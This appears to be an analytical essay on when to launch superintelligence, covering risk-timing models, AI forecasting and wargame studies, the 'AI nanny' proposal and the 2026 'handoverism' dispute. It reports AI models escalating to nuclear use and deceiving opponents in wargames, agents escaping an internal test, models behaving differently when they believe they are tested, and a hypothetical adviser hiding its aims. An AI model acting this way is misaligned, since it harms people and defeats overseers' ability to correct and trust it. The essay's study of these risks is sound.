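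The comparison changes when engineered pandemics and other new technologies are included, because Ord's estimates of the risk from them add up to about 8 percent a century. McAleese treats the arrival of each technology as a dangerous transition. A safe superintelligence that came first could protect people during the other transitions, but if it came last, humanity would have to survive all of them without its help and then face the risk from AI.

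Suppose the risk from AI is 10 percent today and the other technologies carry a combined risk of 8.4 percent. Building superintelligence first would carry a total risk of 10 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for building it last with no progress on safety. Delay would lower the total only if the extra time cut the risk from AI to below about 1.8 percent.

Humanity could change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones, including AI, and speeding up protective ones such as vaccines and alignment methods. This policy is called differential technological development. McAleese prefers it to hurrying superintelligence, though it would take a great deal of international coordination. He thinks an extra year's delay probably lowers the total risk, but a delay of centuries would not.

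### When to stop waiting

The choice can be written as a formula. Let *h* be the yearly background risk, and let *p*(*T*) be the chance of catastrophe if people launch a superintelligence after waiting *T* years. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

*e*^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*(*T*)).

Waiting a little longer reduces the first factor and raises the second. The loss from an extra year is about *h* × (1 − *p*), because background risk matters only if humanity would otherwise have survived the launch. The gain is the amount by which *p* falls. If safety research lowers *p* at a proportional rate *g*, the gain is *g* × *p*. People should stop waiting when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when *gp* = *h*(1 − *p*), or

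*p* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a 2021 model by Binder with setting up the problem in this way.

Suppose that the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year, and that background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Under the rule, launch should happen when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, which takes about 30 years.

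| Years of waiting | Risk from AI at launch | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 94.1% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 90.5% |

With these numbers, launching too early is worse than launching too late. Launching 20 years early lowers the chance of survival by more than four percentage points, while launching 30 years late lowers it by two.

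The wait depends heavily on the pace of safety research. It shrinks to 9 years if that pace is 50 percent a year and grows to 79 years if it is 1 percent. The calculation also assumes that people could launch a superintelligence today, that safety researchers never run out of ideas, and that a safe superintelligence would remove all background risk. If it removed only some of that risk, there would be less reason to hurry.

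Under these assumptions, giving up superintelligence for good is never the best choice. A constant background risk of 0.1 percent a year leaves humanity only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and eventually makes extinction certain. But background risk may not stay constant, since people could also lower it by other means, such as better defenses against disease.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

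Bostrom's paper concerns the survival of people alive today, not of humanity as a whole. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive today will die within decades.

Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, while someone who declines superintelligence will still die. He prefers the example of a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation could be fatal at once, but success would give the patient many more healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die first.

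Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average. A successful superintelligence, he supposes, would develop treatments that keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

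(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

If aging proves hard to treat and people would have only 60 years left instead of 40, the launch is worthwhile when *x* is below 33 percent. Bostrom also gives a general formula. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after superintelligence, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching when

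*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after superintelligence lasted 60 years and was twice as good as life now, the limit would be 67 percent.

The weakest assumption here is life extension. Nobody has yet stopped a human from aging, and even a superintelligence would need time to run trials and a way to get the treatment to eight billion people. Bostrom's 60-year case partly meets this objection, since it needs only a modest medical advance. But even a small chance of very long lives can dominate the result. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people have 1,400 years left to live and a 90 percent chance that they still have only 40. The average is 176 years, so a launch would raise life expectancy even with a 77 percent chance of killing everyone. Readers who distrust such speculative figures have good reason to doubt the conclusion too.

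### How ordinary deaths shorten the wait

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a risk of death of about 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the background risk to humanity in the earlier example. Using that figure in the timing rule greatly changes the answer. The table again assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly background risk | Risk from AI at which to launch | Wait |
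|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's, counting only nature, nuclear war and environmental damage | 0.003% | 0.03% | 65 years |
| Humanity's, counting all dangers other than AI | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| That of people alive today | 2.5% | 20% | None |

Bostrom's own formula gives a slightly longer wait, between three and a half and eight months, because it also includes the years people live while waiting and the deaths that would still occur afterward. The length depends on whether "10 percent a year" means a continuous rate or a drop of a tenth after each full year. The calculations below use the second meaning, as Bostrom does.

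A person can move from 30 years to a few months without changing any belief about AI. Both optimists and pessimists about alignment could do so by measuring deaths among people now alive instead of the chance that humanity ends. Much of the dispute over Bostrom's paper is therefore about values.

A higher starting risk lengthens the wait, but not always by much. If the risk begins at 50 percent, Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

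| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 9 years |
| 10% | 9 years |
| 50% | 4 years |
| 90% | Under 2 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if research makes AI safer very quickly, and if research achieves almost nothing, people die while waiting and gain little in return. The first row is hard to accept because it means taking a 50% chance of killing everyone on the grounds that the odds are improving too slowly. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait for decades in the same situation.

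Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken the case for hurrying. If ordinary research, or AI too weak to be dangerous, cut the death rate to a tenth of its present level, the eight-month wait in the example would become about 24 years. Bostrom agrees that good anti-aging treatments would justify a much longer delay, and says that confidence that they are coming would be enough. He gives no estimate in the paper of how likely such progress is, but thinks it more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, because medical trials are slow and treatments take time to reach most of the world.

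He also thinks that if the death rate changed suddenly around the time superintelligence becomes possible, it would more likely rise than fall. AI systems just short of that level might help people make biological weapons or start wars. That would be a reason to keep any delay short, but it could also be a reason not to build those systems.

### Whose survival counts

In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting future people. He calculated that our region of the universe could support so many people that each second's delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Even a long delay would waste only a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would waste all of it. If the future could last a billion years,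 one percent of it is 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

The two papers are consistent. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cared mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people would otherwise die before they could benefit. The 2026 paper develops that argument in detail and leaves future generations for later work.

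Leaving them out makes a large difference. When a heart patient dies, the rest of the world carries on and the patient's children may live full lives, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave no survivors. Bostrom's calculation treats the certain death of one person in five as equal to a one-in-five chance that everyone dies, because each person's own risk is the same. Most people would regard the second as far worse.

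In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he regards this standpoint as only one part of a more complex ethical view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live in thousands of years, so the standpoint is closer to ordinary politics than the concern for the far future in his earlier work. Most public spending probably does give those people little weight, but that is different from being indifferent to whether they will exist, and governments do make some long-term plans, such as storing nuclear waste safely for centuries.

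A commenter on the paper noticed that even a modest concern for future people changes the result. Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations. In the example with a starting risk of 20 percent, they could then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 6 percent.

Häggström objects that the paper also ignores most of what living people want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to the age of 1,000. People may want their grandchildren to grow up, or the world they know to continue, more than they want extra centuries for themselves. He thinks it would be unacceptably paternalistic to launch a superintelligence against their wishes on the theory that they misunderstand their own interests.

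Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people who are already alive. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers, so he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. That seems reasonable, but it does not cover a wish for humanity to continue, which no opposing wish offsets.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

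Bostrom then adds several complications to his model. Their effects are easiest to see in the same example, with a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year:

- **Discounting:** Many people care less about benefits the further off they are. If each year ahead counts 3 percent less than the one before, the distant centuries of a very long life lose most of their value. The best wait rises from eight months to more than two and a half years.
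- **Better lives:** If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it becomes best to launch at once. This effect has a limit. However wonderful the life to come, it would still be better to wait if the risk were above about 34 percent, because the wait would improve people's chances of ever reaching it.
- **Caution:** People usually value an extra ten years more when they expect to live 30 years than when they expect to live 1,390. Adding a moderate amount of this caution, based on studies of how people value length of life, brings the wait back up to about a year.

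None of these changes produces a wait of decades in this example, which fits Bostrom's claim that they adjust the basic result without overturning it. But all the variations assume that only existing people's years of life matter, which makes the claim less reassuring. The measure of caution also comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it applies to a choice between 40 years and 1,400.

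The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live through a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. People in poverty have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable. Many philosophers and economists think public policy should give extra weight to the interests of those who are worse off, a position called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this position favors an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would generally benefit from one.

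This conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. A 20-year-old who might die in an AI catastrophe has lived far fewer years than an 85-year-old, and if that makes the 20-year-old worse off, the young deserve priority. Bostrom answers with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a drug, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it merely for having lived fewer years so far.

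Bostrom takes more seriously the idea that about 70 years make a full life and that further years add little. If that were right, an early launch would risk depriving the young of a full life that the old have already had, and the best wait would be significantly longer. He suspects that the idea appeals to people because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

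### Moving fast, then pausing

The calculations so far assume that people could launch a superintelligence today. Bostrom's fuller model has two phases. In the first, nobody can build the system yet, and safety researchers have to work with weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but is not yet in wide use.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and could use its abilities in their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and little after that. In many of the scenarios he tries, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years at the start of the second phase. If people could also control the length of the first phase, it would often be best to shorten it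 to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

In another version of Bostrom's model, people do not know how dangerous the system is and learn about it from tests. They do better to make the launch depend on the results than to set a date in advance. But the results may be falsely reassuring. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 percent of the time, so a few passes are not enough to distinguish it from one with a 10 percent chance.

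The plan depends on the system staying under control during the pause and on developers being able to stop. Both are hard to guarantee. Agents escaped OpenAI's internal test in July 2026, and Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. Hurrying through the first phase and then failing to pause in the second would be the worst combination, because developers would miss both the early safety work and the work meant for the pause.

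Bostrom warns that nobody can simply choose a launch date and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For such reasons, he writes, the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." Häggström finds this unconvincing because he thinks a philosopher who publishes the case for speed and postpones the case for future generations is responsible for how policymakers use the published argument. Still, someone who cites the 97 percent figure as a reason to race is claiming more than Bostrom does.

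### What people would risk for prosperity

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) supposes that AI would make consumption grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it would carry a 1 percent chance of human extinction. He uses what Americans pay to avoid danger to estimate that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

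One year of using the AI therefore brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, so people should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent and they should not use it at all.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using the AI. The timing depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as economists commonly assume, they should stop after four and a half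 years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits of AI from then on. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking. A higher number in the first column means that the value of extra consumption falls faster.

| Rate of decline | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
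|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a rate of 2 or more, no amount of money can raise well-being above a certain ceiling, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports that when the rate is above 1, people should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

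Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than money does. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises it from a few percent to more than a quarter, because a longer life can make up for a chance of early death in a way that money cannot. Jones's and Bostrom's models therefore both support the conclusion that life extension makes a large risk look acceptable, and that most people would have little reason to take the risk without it.

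In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI brings only wealth, as one would expect from *Astronomical Waste*. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that people must choose between using AI now and never using it. If they could wait, make AI safer and then get the same longer lives, later generations would lose very little from the delay.

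Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out delay and spending on safety. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends Jones's model to include the option of pausing to make AI safer, and corrected results from August 2025 show that some pause is best in certain cases. Jones also notes that the model, like Bostrom's, treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that many people would reject this equivalence.

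### Whether faster progress makes humanity safer

Jones assumes that an economy without AI faces no risk of extinction. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued for a large American lead in AI, drop that assumption. In their model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk, and humanity can survive long term only if it eventually reaches levels where the risk falls toward zero.

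Suppose humanity must pass through 50 years of technology that carries a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year before reaching safety. The total risk would be about 4.9 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the total risk would be about 2.5 percent. If progress stopped partway through, the danger would never end, and extinction would eventually be certain.

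Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that as people grow richer, they become more willing to give up some consumption for safety. Existential risk may therefore rise and later fall as an economy develops, as some kinds of pollution have done. In their simulation, the risk starts to decline about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long term. If technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years, that chance rises by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the pattern easy to see, so the simulation is not a forecast.

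The result changes if the danger comes from developing a technology instead of living with it. Suppose humanity has to carry out 50 experiments, each with a 0.1 percent chance of ending the world. The total risk is again about 4.9 percent, but it is the same whether the experiments take 50 years or 25. The only way to reduce it is to make the experiments safer or do fewer of them. The arrival of superintelligence fits this description better, since most of its danger lies in the transition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress could raise or lower this kind of risk. In a later version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is usually above zero and may be high.

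They do not present this as an argument against regulation. In their model, much of the benefit of growth comes from richer societies adopting strict safety rules sooner, and the benefit could disappear if governments made bad enough choices.

Their main result also concerns progress in all technologies together. They describe a case in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures arrive at their old pace. In that case, a catastrophe that humanity had some chance of avoiding becomes certain. A race to build superintelligence is more like that case than like general economic growth, unless AI speeds up safety work at least as much as it speeds up the danger.

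## Whether AI would manage existential risks better than people

The case for hurrying depends on the hope that a superintelligence would protect people from nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers. That hope can mean four different things, and people often use evidence for a modest version to support a much stronger one.

| Role of the AI | Example | What people can do if it goes wrong |
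|---|---|---|
| Adviser | It estimates the chance that a border clash will become a war | Ignore the estimate |
| Defensive tool | It finds a flaw in a power grid's software and writes a repair | Test the repair first, or switch the tool off |
| Decision-maker | It orders a quarantine or a military response | Overrule it, if they notice in time |
| Permanent ruler | It governs and stops anyone from replacing it | Nothing |

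The less chance people have to correct a mistake, the stronger the evidence should be before they give an AI the role.

### How badly people manage these risks

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. In 1979, American commanders' screens showed what looked like a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers.

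It is alarming that so much depended on one officer's guess. But in both cases a computer gave the false alarm and people caught it. The near-misses show that the whole arrangement was dangerous, but they don't show that machines would have done better alone.

People also neglect slow or unlikely dangers. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, while a program that prevents a pandemic may produce nothing voters can see for decades. Governments find it hard to act together. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system, and talks on adding one collapsed in 2001.

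An AI doesn't have to win elections, and it could watch for a rare danger for fifty years without its attention lapsing. But the people who instruct it would still face elections and rivals. A government that neglects pandemics can ignore an AI's warnings about them, which is why some people want AI to do more than advise.

### AI as an adviser

Forecasts are the best evidence about AI's judgment because anyone can compare them with what happened. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 contest, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

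The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in six contests, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's score | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
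| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The two 2026 results are too close to show that either side was better. In spring the professionals outscored the bots on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. The best individuals are still human, though the number of professionals who beat every bot fell from nine in the spring to four of the ten in the summer.

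Other contests gave similar results. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. That comparison is less direct, because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

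Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the idea of parity. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to news. It also says that language models have not matched the company's superforecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is right that Metaculus asks short-term questions.

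Existential risks are harder to forecast because they are rare. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The chance of twenty years without a nuclear war would be 82 percent if the first adviser is right and 98 percent if the second is, so even two decades of results would hardly show which of them to believe.

Governments also need conditional forecasts. A president deciding whether to arm an ally wants to know how likely war is with the weapons and without them. The president can take only one of these options, so nobody can directly check the forecast for the other. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among those that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can answer well.

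AI could still improve decisions simply by making good forecasts cheap. Alexander points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A health ministry could not afford this for every suspicious outbreak, but it could ask an AI about each one.

### AI as a tool of defense

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought argue that people should speed up the uses of AI that make humanity safer. These uses include tools for understanding the world, cooperating, and addressing particular dangers. Getting such a tool even a few months earlier could matter if it then arrives before the danger it protects against.

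One such tool could look for new diseases in sewage. Laboratories would sequence the genetic material in samples from many cities, and software would look for unfamiliar sequences that were becoming more common. This could reveal an engineered virus that no existing test was designed to find. For arms control, AI could compare thousands of satellite images and point inspectors to new construction. In both cases, people can check the results by retesting the sample or visiting the site.

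The best evidence so far comes from software. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how frontier AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure in October 2026, which set off an urgent effort to repair them. He notes that attackers can use the same ability. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites that same month. An attacker needs only one flaw that a defender has missed, or one customer who has not installed the repair.

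The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks hostile AI messages much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he points out that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to compare his reasoning with that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy thinks people could not recover from an existential catastrophe.

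LeCun's argument works well for computer crime, where companies can repair their systems after an attack and try again, but less well for an engineered pandemic that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Defensive AI is most useful when people have some warning of a danger or can survive the first failure.

### AI that takes the decisions

People who want AI to make decisions often point to self-driving cars. If statistics show that these cars kill fewer people than human drivers, it seems wrong to insist on human drivers. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that proponents apply the same reasoning to preventing disasters. They think that once AI is demonstrably better at this, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

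The argument is good where statistics exist. Cars make millions of ordinary journeys, and testing can continue after a crash. There will never be enough nuclear crises to provide similar statistics, so researchers have to use simulations.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first wargames with language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had a language model play all eight countries in an imaginary world for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict and tended to start arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare, but the GPT-4 version without safety training once justified one with the words "We have it! Let's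 use it."

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models reasoned skillfully about their opponents and sometimes deceived them. None chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing.

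These figures are less frightening than they look. Payne designed the games as nuclear crises, escalating had no real consequences for the models, and developers have since replaced all of those models. The studies also didn't compare the models with human players, who might be reckless in a game too.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they depended heavily on the instructions and on which model was used. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices. When the models simulated the experts' discussions, there was implausibly little disagreement among the players. A government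 that tested its plans with such a simulation would miss objections that real advisers might raise.

Together, the studies give no reason to think that these models would have handled a nuclear crisis better than people. They are much weaker evidence about current models, but anyone who wants to give a current model authority in such a crisis should first show that it would do better than people.

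### Goertzel's "AI nanny"

If every government had its own capable AI, each AI would work for its own side, and rivalries could go on much as before. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel instead proposed a single worldwide guardian in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* The "singularity" is the point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding. The guardian would be more intelligent than people, but not enormously so. It would watch the world through surveillance systems, command many robots, and stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, including more dangerous AI. It would also help end disease and scarcity.

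Goertzel wanted to give it several limits:

- It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or quickly making itself more intelligent.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its goals.
- It would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

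A treaty to hold back dangerous AI can fail if one country cheats by running a secret laboratory, which an AI nanny could find and close. Developers might also find the nanny easier to align than a full superintelligence, because it would be only moderately intelligent.

But building a nanny that stays within these limits is itself an alignment problem. Developers would have to give it goals that never drifted and a reliable sense of what most people would reject. If they could do that, they would have solved much of the problem that made the nanny necessary. Developers who wrongly believed they had succeeded would be giving a faulty AI an army and orders to stop anyone from building a rival.

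Governments would also have to agree on the nanny's instructions before anyone switched it on, which is hard for the same reasons a treaty is hard.

The nanny would also be, in effect, a permanent ruler for everyone alive. It would eventually step down, but in favor of another AI. Defenders can reply that a guardian people can dismiss is weak, since a dictator or a terrorist might dismiss it too. Others accept AI rule only because they see no alternative. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

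### Whether the argument assumes that the AI is trustworthy

Bostrom writes that an *aligned* superintelligence could help people avoid war and counter new biological weapons. McAleese goes further and says that an aligned superintelligence could by definition remove all further existential risks, because it would not be dangerous itself and would be powerful enough to deal with every other danger. Both claims may be true, but they describe an AI that people already have good reason to trust, and the dispute is over whether anyone can build one.

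Some arguments for superintelligence avoid this circularity. Bostrom's calculations include a chance that the AI kills everyone, so they weigh the benefits of success against the harm of failure. The reasoning becomes circular when someone uses the benefits of a trustworthy AI to dismiss the danger of building an untrustworthy one.

Skill at forecasting does not show that an AI has good aims. A burglar may be good at predicting when a house will be empty. An AI adviser with hidden aims could answer honestly whenever people could check its answers, then mislead them on a crucial question they couldn't check. A long record of accurate forecasts would make people more likely to believe the false answer.

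The circularity objection has less force against AI in modest roles. People can score a forecast or test a software repair without knowing the AI's ultimate goals. They have much less protection when an AI commands an army, because its orders may not reveal a bad goal until it is too late to stop them.

### Shared mistakes

Copies of an AI share its faults. If five independent advisers each have an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. But if the advisers are identical copies that always give the same answer, the majority will be right only 80 percent of the time, no matter how many there are.

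Different AI models make somewhat different mistakes, and builders of forecasting bots try to use this by combining models. According to Metaculus, the best open-source bot in the spring contest combined several models and included xAI's Grok partly because its errors tended to differ from the others'. In the summer contest, however, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten, because the larger team included so many weak forecasters.

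People share mistakes too. Before 2020, Britain had prepared mainly for an influenza pandemic, not a coronavirus one. But South Korea made its own plans, and it had learned different lessons from an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015. A single AI that planned for every country would remove that variety. If many governments want AI advice, they would be safer using models from different developers and keeping some experts who work without AI.

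### Legitimacy and the power to correct

Even an AI that made excellent decisions might have no right to make them, just as competence doesn't give a dictator the right to rule. When people accept a bad election result, it is often because they had a vote and will have another. An AI that imposed a better policy against their wishes would take away their say in the decision.

A vote to appoint an AI ruler that nobody could remove would take the same choice away from every later voter. One defense of such a vote is that elected governments already let central banks set interest rates, but a parliament can change a central bank's powers if things go badly.

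The power to correct an AI also depends on understanding what it is doing. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might then keep a legal right to overrule AI systems but never know when to use it.

### Handing over authority in reversible steps

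The most promising reply to these objections is to hand over authority gradually and keep each step reversible. An AI might first recommend which synthetic DNA orders a supplier should inspect. If its recommendations proved better than the staff's, the supplier could let it hold a suspicious order for 24 hours so that a person could review it. The permission would expire after a year unless the supplier renewed it, and the staff would keep checking some orders themselves to maintain their skill.

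Such a plan works best when the AI's mistakes are easy to undo. If an AI wrongly holds a laboratory's order, the laboratory is delayed by a day, but a mistaken missile launch cannot be undone. So it could be reasonable to let an AI delay dangerous actions long before anyone considers letting it start them.

Reversible steps have two weaknesses. An AI may behave well while it has little power and differently once it has a lot, and some models already behave better when they think they are being tested. A step can also become hard to reverse without anyone deciding that it should. If a hospital lets its last experienced planners retire because AI does their work, its right to switch the AI off is of little use. Competition makes this more likely, because a hospital that keeps spare staff has higher costs than one that doesn't.

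Neither weakness rules out gradual delegation, but both limit how much authority an AI should be given because of a good record. Ten years of safely holding DNA orders would be good evidence that it could keep doing so, but poor evidence that it could safely command an army.

### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to argue about these questions in public. Critics called the willingness to let AI take control of humanity's future "handoverism". Ball had told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that AI would displace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that people held this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not good.

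On November 25, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also cited Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to give AI control where lives and safety were at stake, and that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracies if their enemies used them first. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

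Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said "I want people to have the agency over the future" and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

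Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He said he opposes AI governing people but often supports AI carrying out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report.

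Amodei's distinction is useful, but some decisions fall on both sides of it. Choosing which patient receives a donated liver is a task an AI could complete, and it is also an exercise of power over who lives. Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty, because a country could let AI choose targets while its elected government remained formally in charge of the war.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer Amodei's support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks Amodei's denial matches what he has consistently said in public, and regards much of the criticism as a talking point spread by OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

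Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is that the leaders of all the companies say people should stay in control, but none has explained how this would work once AI is far more capable than people. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that is better than handing control to AI. Wang's and Altman's statements would be more convincing if they came with limits on what their companies will build.

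### How much authority the evidence justifies

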